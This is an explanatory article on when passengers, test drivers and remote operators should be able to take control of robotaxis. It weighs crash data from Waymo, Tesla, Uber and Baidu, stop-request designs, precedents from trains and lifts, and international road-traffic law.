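Waymo's later simulations mostly compare its system with a person who has been driving all along, and who therefore has an easier task than someone taking over from a machine halfway through a manoeuvre. Waymo (2022) found that its system avoided collisions at least as well as NIEON, a model of an unimpaired human driver whose eyes are always on the danger. After a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company's modelling suggested that a human driver would have hit the child at twice the speed, according to the news site Electrek. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, has yet to determine the cause. Waymo does not appear to have published a newer count of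 the crashes that its operators' takeovers prevented.

### The Mountain View crash

In October 2018 a Waymo was driving itself at about 21 mph (34 km/h) along El Camino Real in Mountain View, California. A car in the lane to its left began to move over to get round a box truck. The test driver took control "out of an abundance of caution", in the words of Waymo's crash report (2018), and started moving into the lane on the right. A motorcyclist doing about 28 mph (45 km/h) had just entered that lane to overtake. The motorcycle and the Waymo's right rear corner collided, and the motorcyclist went to hospital.

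Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) treats the crash as a human error. John Krafcik, then the company's chief executive, said the test driver was focused on the car ahead, while the system was also tracking the motorcycle. According to Krafcik's account in Digital Trends, the system avoided a collision in a simulation by slowing down and moving slightly to one side within its lane. TechHQ's *Human crashes robot-driven car* objects that Waymo released no data that would let anyone check this.

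The objection is fair, but part of Waymo's case doesn't depend on the simulation. The motorcyclist was in the right-hand lane, which the Waymo entered only because the test driver steered into it. If the system had stayed in its lane, this collision couldn't have happened. Outsiders can't check whether the Waymo would have hit the merging car instead. To avoid that car, Waymo's software would have had to slow down in time, and the simulation had to assume what the merging driver would do next.

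The test driver was reasonably alarmed, since a car was moving into the Waymo's path. If the simulation is right, the intervention was still needless in the formula's sense. This kind of mistake is hard to train away, because the driver correctly noticed a danger, reacted promptly and chose a standard response. The motorcycle was gaining on the Waymo by only about 3 metres per second, so a look in the mirror would probably have revealed it, but someone avoiding a collision may not think they have time to look.

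This was the second crash in one year to follow a trained person's input. This input was deliberate, whereas four months earlier a Waymo operator had dozed off and accidentally touched the accelerator. The two crashes show that k, the chance that a needless intervention causes a crash, is above zero for trained drivers. Estimating k would also require the number of needless interventions that ended harmlessly, which Waymo hasn't published.

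### How many crashes are left to prevent

Driverless robotaxis help make up for some of the missing data. Their crash rate with no driver is an upper limit on the rate of crashes that even a perfect passenger could prevent by intervening.

Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) puts the difference at 841 crashes. If 841 is 82% of the crashes expected from human drivers, they would have had about 1,026 over the same distance, and Waymo's cars had about 185, or one every 1.5 million miles.

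A passenger who prevented every one of these crashes, but also intervened needlessly once every 1,000 km, as in the invented example, would make 2,400 needless interventions for each injury crash prevented. The passenger would do more good than harm only if fewer than one in 2,400 of those needless interventions injured somebody.

No real passenger could prevent every crash. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026, each serious enough to cause an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. A passenger can do very little about a pickup truck that hits the car from behind. If passengers could prevent one crash in ten, the limit would fall to one needless intervention in 24,000. Untrained passengers seem unlikely to stay below that, given how people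 steer and brake when startled.

This argument depends on Waymo's crash record, most of which comes from the company's own analysis. The differences are large in each city for which it gives figures for the worst crashes:

| Crashes causing serious injury or death, per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 0.00 | 0.15 |
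| All locations | 0.01 | 0.21 |

These figures come from Waymo's safety website. The comparisons include crashes regardless of who was at fault (Waymo, 2026), so they don't depend on the company's view of who caused each one.

Independent researchers reached a similar conclusion from older data. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* describes an analysis of federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. The researchers excluded minor scrapes, which robotaxi companies must report but human drivers often don't, and judged that only 22% of 736 crashes were serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police. Waymos were involved in 89 of these crashes, 64 without a driver and 25 under supervision. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

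Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, points out that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo's cars also drove on slower streets. Half of their crashes were on roads with limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

The relevant comparison is between the system alone and the same system with a person who may intervene. How the system compares with the average human driver matters less, because a system far safer than that driver can still benefit from an attentive supervisor, and a system less safe than that driver can become even less safe when someone keeps grabbing the wheel.

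#### Errors that haven't become crashes

Crash records can also make a system look safer than it is, because some dangerous errors end harmlessly by luck. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymos drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt and there were no collisions, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" and banned it (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The department said similar incidents had occurred in May. Waymo filed two safety recalls within days of the ban, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*.

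In the formula, e was higher on freeways than the crash record suggested, and c happened to produce no crashes. The average of 2.4 million km between injury crashes comes largely from city streets, so it is a poor guide to the risk at freeway road works. A person could also have caught these errors, because cones, workers and a line of police cars are easy to recognise, and a supervisor might have had several seconds to act.

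Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways in every city but continued testing there with trained specialists behind the wheel. This response fits the break-even condition well, because supervision helps most where the system still makes errors that a watchful person would notice.

#### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's record is harder to interpret, because many of its robotaxis have carried a safety monitor, an employee who watches the car and can stop it. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles in Austin. The average human driver would have had roughly four over that distance by one estimate and 1.6 by another. But Tesla was then withholding its descriptions of the crashes. When it released them in May, they showed that most of the crashes involved inattentive people driving into or sideswiping a Tesla, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in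 Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

There were 43 crash reports by November 2026, with a median speed before the crash of 1 mph, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. Tesla reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October. That excludes trips with a monitor aboard, so it doesn't necessarily contradict a September crash report from Dallas, in which a rider said they had sought medical care after the car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph (summarised in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*).

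A crash rate recorded with monitors aboard already excludes the crashes they prevented and includes any they caused. As Electrek noted in late 2025, Tesla hasn't published how often its monitors prevent crashes. Without that number, the public figures can't show whether its cars are safe enough to need no monitor or whether monitors are preventing crashes every day.

Comparing crashes with and without a human driver would not help either. AutoGuide describes eight crashes involving the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. Four involved engineering prototypes with test drivers at the wheel, and both injuries occurred in these. But three of those four crashes were on highways, one at 53 mph, whereas the robotaxi service kept to slow streets and car parks. Companies put people behind the wheel where they trust the system least, so supervised cars can easily have worse crash records even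 if the supervisors are excellent.

### What training adds

Waymo chooses operators with good driving records and trains them in how its cars behave, defensive driving and the effects of fatigue. It strictly limits their phone use and continually monitors them for drowsiness. Schwall and colleagues expect these operators to avoid collisions better than somebody driving an ordinary car, because the operators don't have to navigate or steer and can give their full attention to the road. The researchers also warn that the operators' performance doesn't predict how the general population would do.

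Other companies can follow published guidance. SAE International's J3018 covers road testing of prototype systems, and in 2019 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, issued a best practice on selecting, training and overseeing test drivers. Such guidance doesn't show how many crashes the training prevents.

Training should improve several terms. Operators who know the system's weaknesses should catch more of its errors (h), and those who know how it normally behaves should make fewer unnecessary interventions (f). Practice at taking over should make each intervention less dangerous (k). The Mountain View driver presumably had all these advantages, so the improvement has limits.

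#### Waiting for something to happen

A supervisor's attention tends to decline when nothing happens. Psychologists have known this since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. The volunteers missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour.

The jumps came far more often than a good ADS makes errors. If a car averages 40 km/h and makes a dangerous error every 10,000 km, its operator sees one every 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work. With a tenth as many errors, the operator waits more than a year. In 2019, Waymo's operators prevented one contact per 360,000 km, which at the same speed is 9,000 hours, or more than four working years. The share of errors caught, h, may therefore fall as the system improves, because each operator has less to do and more reason to believe that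 nothing will go wrong.

The crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is a clear example of a supervisor failing to intervene. A Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Federal investigators found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each change disrupted its prediction of where she was going.

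Uber had also programmed the system to delay emergency manoeuvres by one second, to avoid reacting violently to false alarms, and had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. Uber relied on the operator to act instead. The operator, distracted by a phone, looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed. They blamed the operator's distraction, but also Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its failure to guard against complacency. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

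Uber's design depended on a human to supervise the car, a job that people do badly. Adding a supervisor to an automated car doesn't simply add safety, because engineers may remove a safeguard in the belief that the supervisor will replace it. If the supervisor is then looking at a phone, the car is more dangerous than it would have been with the safeguard and no supervisor.

Companies now watch their operators more closely, but crashes under supervision continue. *Avride faces NHTSA probe after 16 robotaxi crashes* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into the robotaxi company Avride in May 2026 after identifying 16 crashes, one of which caused a minor injury. The cars had safety drivers at the wheel, according to The Autopian's *This Autonomous Vehicle Firm is Being Investigated For Crashes With Safety Drivers*. The number of crashes those drivers prevented isn't public,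 so the 16 crashes show only that the drivers didn't prevent every crash.

#### Injuries without a crash

Test drivers can also be hurt while supervising the car. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports that test drivers for Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, suffered at least 24 injuries, including whiplash and sprains, from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. In one case, a moving steering wheel caught a driver's hand. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes a driver in Phoenix who couldn't work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no apparent reason.

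Both articles draw on workplace safety records that TechCrunch obtained. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* adds that injuries have risen as companies, particularly Waymo, expand into new cities and drive more test miles. The rise may therefore reflect more testing rather than harsher braking.

The break-even condition counts only crashes, so it leaves out these injuries. Putting a supervisor in the car creates this risk, and training does little to reduce it, because the car has already braked too hard by the time anyone notices.

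### Crashes under remote control

According to SelfDrivingCars360, Tesla lets remote operators drive its robotaxis at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) to reposition them or get them out of awkward places. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* lists the crashes that have resulted.

| Date and place | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
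| January 2026, Austin | Construction barrier | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | Tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | Dumpster | 1 mph |

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reports that the total was still five in late November. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a safety monitor was behind the wheel in both of the faster crashes, so having a monitor there didn't prevent them.

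Crash reports cover only collisions, which explains why every remote intervention in them ended in one, a pattern Electrek finds notable. The crash rate can't be calculated from these reports because Tesla doesn't disclose how often its remote operators drive. Five crashes would be dreadful in 50 interventions but might be acceptable in 50,000.

In these cases, it is unusually clear what the system would have done alone. At least three of the cars had stopped or would not proceed, and would probably have stayed where they were. A stationary car can still cause a crash, but on a dead-end street in Houston the risk was small. The operators had almost no crashes to prevent, so even a low chance of hitting something meant that remote driving caused more crashes than it prevented. Remote driving may still be worthwhile, because its purpose is to get the car moving again, and that benefit may outweigh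 minor damage such as a scraped bumper.

Waymo is more cautious about remote driving. In February 2026, it told Senator Ed Markey that it had never used it, according to Electrek. Waymo's tool for moving a stuck car remotely is limited to 2 mph and fixed steering angles, and the company said nobody had used it outside training. The fixed angles keep an operator from turning into a fence, but the operator could still have hit the tree stump.

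### Trained operators and untrained passengers

None of these crash and disengagement records compares trained operators with untrained occupants in the same situations. Waymo's riders produce almost no data on interventions because, unlike its operators, they are not allowed to drive. Researchers therefore have to use experiments on ordinary drivers to estimate how much worse passengers would do, but those experiments leave out most of what distinguishes passengers from drivers.

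The formula does show how quickly modest differences could add up. Solving it for e gives the error rate at which a person's interventions stop being useful:

e = (f · k) / (h · c)

The values below are again invented, with c fixed at 0.2.

| | Errors caught (h) | Needless interventions (f) | Chance that one causes a crash (k) | Interventions help if the system errs more than once every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
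| Trained operator | 80% | One per 5,000 km | 0.2% | 400,000 km |
| Passenger | 10% | One per 1,000 km | 5% | 400 km |

Compared with the trained operator, the passenger is assumed to catch an eighth as many errors, intervene needlessly five times as often and be 25 times as likely to crash when doing so. Together, these make the ratio of crashes caused to crashes prevented a thousand times higher for the passenger. A passenger's interventions would therefore help only in a car that made a dangerous error at least once every 400 km, and no company should carry passengers in such a car. A trained operator's interventions would help until dangerous errors were rarer than one every 400,000 km.

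Different guesses would change both thresholds a lot. If passengers almost never touched the controls unless something was plainly wrong, f would be tiny and their interventions could help even in a good car. Researchers could measure this by putting trained operators and ordinary passengers through the same scenes in a simulator with working controls. Most of the scenes would have to look alarming but be handled safely by the system, since an experiment with only real emergencies would measure how many errors people catch but not how often they interfere.

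## What passengers can do without driving

Passengers who can't drive safely still need a way to end a ride that has gone wrong. A stop request is far easier for them than taking the wheel, because the system still does the driving. But it only helps if stopping is the right thing to do and they can get out safely afterwards.

### From the button to the kerb

After a passenger presses "Pull over" in a Waymo, the car has to find a place to stop. According to the passenger safety plan in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004 (Tier 2)* (2026), the car puts the safety of passengers and other road users first, but also considers parking laws, the passenger's experience and the effect on traffic. It uses its sensors to look for free kerb space and its map to identify the type of road. Waymo uses the same approach when the car needs to reach a minimal risk condition, so a passenger who presses the button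 after smelling smoke apparently starts the same kind of search as one who just wants to get out early.

Once the car has stopped, it warns anyone opening a door if a cyclist is approaching, and a symbol on the roof shows other road users that somebody is getting out. Any passenger can call support from the screen, even if someone else booked the ride. Waymo's staff typically answer within 60 seconds. Calling support is a poor way to stop quickly, because a car at 50 km/h travels 833 metres in 60 seconds.

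Zoox involves its staff earlier. According to its *Rider Manual* (2025), when a passenger presses "Pull Over", the support team speaks to the passengers to confirm the request, and the car then pulls over as soon as it is safe. This should prevent accidental stops, but a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres for every second the conversation lasts.

After requesting a stop, a passenger may need help to get out. Zoox's staff help to open the doors. If passengers can't reach support in an emergency, they can pull a handle by the window while pushing the door. Rescuers outside can break a piece of glass and pull another handle, according to a recorded message that Zoox can play through the car's outside speakers (Zoox, 2025).

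After an unexpected stop, the companies generally want passengers to stay in the car. Waymo tells them to keep their seat belts on and contact support. Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* gives similar advice, but tells passengers to leave the car after a collision if they can do so safely.

### Pulling over and stopping now

"Pull over when it's safe" and "stop now" are different commands, and on a fast road stopping immediately can be more dangerous than whatever alarmed the passenger. Suppose a robotaxi stops in a motorway lane just after a bend, where approaching drivers first see it from 150 metres away. A driver doing 110 km/h who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² stops after 124 metres. If the same driver is looking at a phone and reacts two seconds later, the car hits the robotaxi at about 74 km/h.

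Pulling over on such a road can also be frightening. In April 2026, a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas missed its exit, ended up on a highway and tried to pull over while traffic passed at 80 to 90 mph, according to the passenger's account in the Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH* (2026). A support agent came on the line, but the connection dropped seconds later.

Some emergencies can't wait for a free stretch of kerb. Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019), guidance from an industry group, gives the examples of a fire in the cabin, violence between passengers and a collapsing bridge. The consortium recommends a single emergency control that works as follows:

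1. The car looks for a place to stop that is immediately available and out of traffic.
2. If there isn't one, it makes a controlled stop in its lane.
3. It may switch on its hazard lights and wait for the operator's permission before moving again.

The consortium also wants passengers to get an immediate response, such as a spoken message or the car starting to slow down. This seems important because someone who presses a button and notices no response is likely to try something more drastic.

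Passengers may also misuse an emergency stop. The consortium suggests warning labels, careful placement or a control that takes two movements, but a control that is hard to operate by accident may also be hard for a disabled passenger to use. MOIA, Volkswagen's ride-sharing company, has a red SOS/Stop button next to the ordinary support button in its test vehicles. It tries to deter misuse partly by warning passengers that they may be excluded from the test.

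Hard braking can also injure the people inside. In February 2020, a passenger fell from the seat of an automated EasyMile shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, when it stopped suddenly from about 7 mph (11 km/h). In response, NHTSA suspended passenger service on EasyMile shuttles across the United States. At 4 m/s², a vehicle stops from that speed in 0.8 seconds, which leaves little time to grab a rail. The passenger hadn't asked the shuttle to stop, but a requested stop that was just as abrupt could injure people in the same way. Seat belts greatly reduce this risk. Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs* warns riders that they might notice more sudden braking than they are used to, and reminds them to wear their seat belts.

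### What the companies provide

| Service | Ordinary stop request | In an emergency | Opening the doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | "Pull over" on the screen or in the app | Urgent call to support from the screen, or to 911 from the app | By the passenger, once the car has pulled over |
| Zoox | "Pull Over" on the touchscreen, confirmed by support | Overhead button that calls support, not 911 | Touchscreen or support; emergency handle as a last resort |
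| Tesla Cybercab | "Pull Over" on the touchscreen or in the app | Overhead "STOP" button, or a full pull on the door lever | Touchscreen or a light pull on the door lever |

Passengers in Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis have described an SOS button on the ceiling, a screen for calling support and a button that opens the door. Baidu covers the steering wheel, according to Stanford CIS, a research centre for technology law.

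The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so these controls are all a passenger has. According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), the "STOP" button makes the car pull over as soon as it safely can, which may take longer on a highway. Because the car doesn't stop immediately, a frightened passenger could easily conclude that the button is broken.

That passenger might then reach for the door lever. A light pull during a ride does not stop the car, but a full pull releases the door mechanically and makes the car stop in its lane. At high speed, a full pull may make the car pull over instead. The lever's effect thus depends on how hard the passenger pulls and how fast the car is going, and this kind of design causes mode errors. Tesla reserves the full pull for immediate danger and warns that ending a trip improperly could cause a fatal accident.

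In Tesla's earlier Model Y robotaxis, passengers had a "Pull Over" command, and only the safety monitor in the front passenger seat also had "Stop in Lane", according to Not a Tesla App. Teslarati reported that one monitor used "Stop in Lane" when the car seemed to have trouble with a delivery truck that was parking in front of it. Tesla thus gave the riskier command only to an employee, which it couldn't do in a Cybercab with no employee on board.

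### Trains and lifts

Railway engineers have already had to decide what should happen when a passenger demands a stop. On older trains, pulling the emergency cord applied the brakes directly. Current EU technical rules for passenger trains require the passenger alarm to brake the train to a complete stop if it is standing at a platform or just leaving one. Elsewhere, the alarm alerts the driver, and the train brakes automatically if the driver doesn't acknowledge it within about 10 seconds. The driver can still override that braking.

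At a platform, a door may have trapped somebody's coat, and the train has to stop before it drags them along. Between stations, the danger is more likely to be on board. A burning train is much harder to evacuate in a tunnel than at the next station, so the driver needs to be able to keep going.

Robotaxis could follow the same principle by treating a stop request as "stop now" at walking pace and "pull over" on a fast road, much as the Cybercab's lever does. The 10-second limit is also worth copying. Zoox's confirmation call is a little like the driver's acknowledgement, but its manual gives no time after which the car pulls over anyway if support hasn't spoken to the passenger.

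The rules for passenger lifts went further and took the stop switch away from the public. Many older American lifts had a red emergency stop switch that anyone could flip. The American safety code now requires any stop switch in an ordinary passenger lift with solid walls to need a key or be behind a locked cover. European standards generally don't allow one in the car. The usual explanation is that pranksters could strand people between floors, an attacker could stop the lift to trap a victim, and passengers who tried to climb out could fall down the shaft. Passengers still have an alarm that connects them to someone outside.

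The lift is the weaker precedent for robotaxis. A lift normally reaches a floor and opens its doors within seconds, so stopping it early rarely makes anyone safer. A car may be heading for a danger it hasn't detected, and the next safe stopping place may be a kilometre away. But the point about attackers applies to shared rides, where one passenger could stop the car on an empty street to trap another.

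### The comfort of having a button

A stop button may help passengers even if they never press it. In experiments that the psychologists David Glass and Jerome Singer published from 1969 onwards, volunteers worked through random bursts of very loud noise. Some had a switch that would end the noise, but the researchers asked them not to use it unless they had to, and hardly anyone used it. Afterwards, the volunteers with a switch kept trying longer at unsolvable puzzles and made fewer proofreading mistakes than those who had heard the same noise without one.

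This suggests that believing they can stop the car could make passengers calmer, and perhaps less likely to grab the wheel. But unpleasant noise in a laboratory is very different from fear in traffic, and the effect presumably disappears once somebody presses the button and nothing happens.

Robotaxi companies don't appear to publish how often passengers ask their cars to stop, or why. This data would show whether passengers ask mainly in emergencies or for convenience, and how often they do so by mistake. In 2019, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium called for research into which deterrents would work best and whether passengers should be able to cancel an emergency stop.

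### When a stop request isn't enough

#### Circling a car park

In December 2024, a Waymo taking the entrepreneur Mike Johns to an airport in Arizona circled a car park eight times while he asked the support agent to make it stop. Waymo said the delay was about five minutes. A Tesla robotaxi also drove in circles in a car park in Austin, according to InsideEVs' *A Tesla Robotaxi Kept Driving In Circles, Stumped By A Parking Lot*. The safety monitor in the front seat did nothing, so the passenger had to call support.

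Manual control would have helped, since most drivers can find their way out of a car park. But a working stop request should have been enough, because the cars were moving slowly and the passengers could have got out almost anywhere. If a passenger doesn't know about the stop button, the support agent can point it out or, better, stop the car remotely.

Letting the passenger drive would have saved a few minutes but risked hitting someone. Many people walk through car parks, and a passenger in an unfamiliar driver's seat might press the wrong pedal.

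#### Driving into floodwater

Waymo issued a recall in 2026 after several of its robotaxis drove into flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026). In that situation, it could matter a great deal whether the car stops immediately or pulls over. Suppose a passenger notices water 60 metres ahead while the car is doing 40 km/h. If they take 2 seconds to press a button, the car travels 22 metres before it responds. A firm stop at 4 m/s² takes another 15 metres, so the car stops 23 metres short of the water. If it instead keeps going until it finds a free stretch of kerb, it may reach the water first.

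Stopping is the wrong response once the car is in the water, because passengers may be unable to open the doors. If the cabin is still dry and the water outside reaches 60 cm above the bottom of a door one metre wide, the water pushes on the door with a force of about 1,800 newtons, the weight of 180 kg. Pushing at the edge furthest from the hinges halves the force needed, but many people still couldn't open the door. They would need to get out through a window, but Tesla says the Cybercab's windows can't currently open fully.

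A brake pedal would help a passenger who was already in the driver's seat and spotted the water in time, and a steering wheel might also let them reverse out. But people are also bad at judging floodwater. The US National Weather Service warns that more than half of flood drownings happen when someone drives into dangerous water. A passenger with full manual control could drive into a flood that the system had correctly avoided. An emergency stop that works at once, and a remote team that can tell the car to back out, would provide most of the benefit without that danger.

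#### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, in central China. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. Other vehicles rear-ended several of them.

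Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out. One passenger, Lu, spent nearly two hours on a journey that normally takes 20 minutes. He told Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that the car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes a video from Lu in which calls from the car's screen keep getting cut off. He eventually called the police, who arrived with an Apollo Go driver and escorted him off the road. Customer service answered one passenger only after more than 20 calls, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

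The emergency controls worked for at least one passenger, whose car had stopped after turning a corner. The passenger pressed the SOS button, got an answer in 10 to 20 seconds and walked away, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Luckily, the car had stopped where it was easy to get out.

A stop request couldn't have helped in Wuhan because the cars had already stopped in the wrong place. They most likely lost contact with Baidu's servers and stopped where they were as a minimal risk condition. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) gives this as the cause, and Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communications failure was more likely than a fault in the driving software. Baidu hadn't disclosed the cause by September.

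If that explanation is right, the steering and brakes probably still worked, and a licensed passenger might have driven the car to the side of the road. This is an argument for manual control, which doesn't need a network. But manual control would have to work without remote permission, which would make the car easier to steal.

It would also have been dangerous. A passenger in the back might have had to get out into traffic to reach the driver's seat, and would then have had to pull away from a standstill. A car accelerating at 2.5 m/s² takes about 9 seconds to reach 80 km/h. In that time, a lorry behind it travelling at a steady 80 km/h gains about 100 metres on it. Trained operators could have done this more safely, but Baidu would have needed about 100 at once. Baidu's remote drivers could not have helped a car that had lost its connection.

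A better remedy is a car that pulls itself over when it loses contact. Tesla's robotaxis should try to do this at the nearest safe place, according to Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan*. A draft Chinese national standard would require an ADS to respond sensibly on its own when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, 凤凰网科技 reports. China also stopped issuing new Level 4 robotaxi licences after the outage, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. The ability to pull over wouldn't help a car whose steering had failed, but it would have got most of the Wuhan passengers out of the traffic.

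#### The attack in San Francisco

In January 2026, Doug Fulop and two other passengers were riding home in a Waymo when a man began punching its windows, tried to lift it and shouted that he wanted to kill them, Erin Griffith reported in *The New York Times*. The car stayed still because it won't drive while somebody is standing close to it. The passengers called 911 and Waymo's support line. The support staff said they wouldn't direct the car away with a person nearby and that the passengers would be fine with the doors locked.

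The attack lasted about six minutes. Bystanders started cheering the man on, which distracted him, and when he moved far enough away the car drove off. Fulop believed the man would have broken through if he had kept hitting the same window.

Neither stopping nor getting out would have helped. Of the four cases, this is the hardest for a design without manual control because, as Griffith points out, a taxi driver would have driven away.

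Driving away would have been harder for the passengers than for a taxi driver. One of them would have had to climb into the driver's seat while a man hammered on the glass, then pull away with him beside the car and bystanders close by. Many people also take robotaxis home because they have been drinking. The man was trying to open the doors too, and if any occupant could drive the car, he could have driven it had he got in.

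Other passengers have judged the risks differently. When five men on electric bikes surrounded a Waymo in Los Angeles, the passenger, Anders Sorman-Nilsson, felt safe inside and thought a human driver might have panicked and made things worse. The men left after about five minutes, but locked doors stop protecting passengers if attackers break the windows.

Waymo's safety plan also describes a horn that passengers can sound from the screen, and a recorded warning to people outside that the authorities are on their way. These might scare off a vandal, but perhaps not somebody who is already threatening to kill. Waymo couldn't have got the passengers away by moving the car remotely either, because its tool for doing so is limited to 2 mph, which is slower than walking pace.

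It would be better if trained staff used the cameras to confirm the attack, then let the system reverse or pull away as soon as it had a clear path, even with the attacker closer than the car would normally allow. The car could still injure the attacker, and criminals could exploit this procedure if staff misread the scene, but the system would monitor every side of the car at once. Fulop stopped using Waymo for a time. He said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its policy of not intervening when somebody threatens its passengers.

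## Who the law allows to take control

For most of the history of motoring, the law required every car to have a driver who could control it. Article 8 of the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty that binds most European countries and many others, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who is fit to drive and able to control the vehicle at all times. Read literally, this rules out a car that does not brake when the driver presses the pedal.

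An amendment that took effect in 2016 allowed driver assistance systems that met international technical rules. It also allowed systems that didn't, but only if the driver could override them or switch them off. The HAVEit engineers worked under similar law when they let drivers take back control in emergencies that were too fast for the drivers to handle.

### A driver who need not exist

Article 34 bis, in force since July 2022, changed the first principle. The requirement for a driver now counts as met while the vehicle is using an ADS that complies with the applicable technical rules and with national law on its operation. Eight governments drafted the article, and they explain in UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020) that it applies only while a vehicle is using such a system and does not cover driver assistance.

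Because of that condition, the car needs a human driver again as soon as a passenger deactivates the system on the move, and the only candidate is the passenger. The article doesn't forbid a designer to allow this, but a passenger who is 14 or drunk would immediately be breaking the law. An override that leaves the system partly active is harder to classify. If a passenger brakes while the system steers, the car is arguably still "using" its ADS, and the treaty has no category for someone who does only part of the driving.

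The effect of Article 34 bis is also limited to the country whose technical rules and legislation apply, and no country has to accept automated driving because a neighbour does. A fallback user who is lawfully watching a film in one country could therefore have to take over driving at the border.

### The EU's operators who may not drive

The EU has separate rules for cars that need a fallback user and cars that don't. UN Regulation 157 covers motorway systems such as Drive Pilot and lets a person take over at speed. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area or on a fixed route, as well as automated valet parking. The European Commission has since amended it, and the current version dates from 24 March 2026, so details of the 2022 text may have changed.

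The 2022 text gives several people some power over the vehicle, and withholds driving from most of them.

| Person | What they may do | May they drive? |
|---|---|---|
| Any occupant | Request a stop, call a remote operator if the service relies on one, get out once the vehicle is stationary | No such power as an occupant |
| On-board operator | Activate or deactivate the system, request a stop, change the route, confirm a proposed manoeuvre at a standstill | No |
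| Remote intervention operator | The same tasks from outside, where this is safe | No |
| Driver of a dual-mode vehicle | Drive in manual mode, after switching at a standstill | Yes |
| Person using the low-speed manual mode | Drive at up to 6 km/h for maintenance or after the vehicle has brought itself to a stop | Yes |

The on-board operator may deactivate the ADS, even though the ADS must continue to perform the driving task. These rules are compatible if the operator deactivates the ADS only when the vehicle is stationary, or if deactivation makes the system stop the vehicle before it shuts down. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving takes the latter approach. A "technical supervisor", who is usually outside the vehicle, can deactivate it at any time, and the vehicle must then put itself into a minimal risk condition.

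A dual-mode vehicle has a driver's seat and can drive itself or let a person drive. It may change between the two modes only when it is standing still, so somebody who grabs the wheel at 50 km/h can't become the driver until the vehicle stops. Stopping takes at least 24 metres and 3.5 seconds at 4 m/s², the highest deceleration the system should normally aim for. This rule avoids the danger of a startled person steering a moving car, but it also prevents them from swerving when that might avoid hitting a child.

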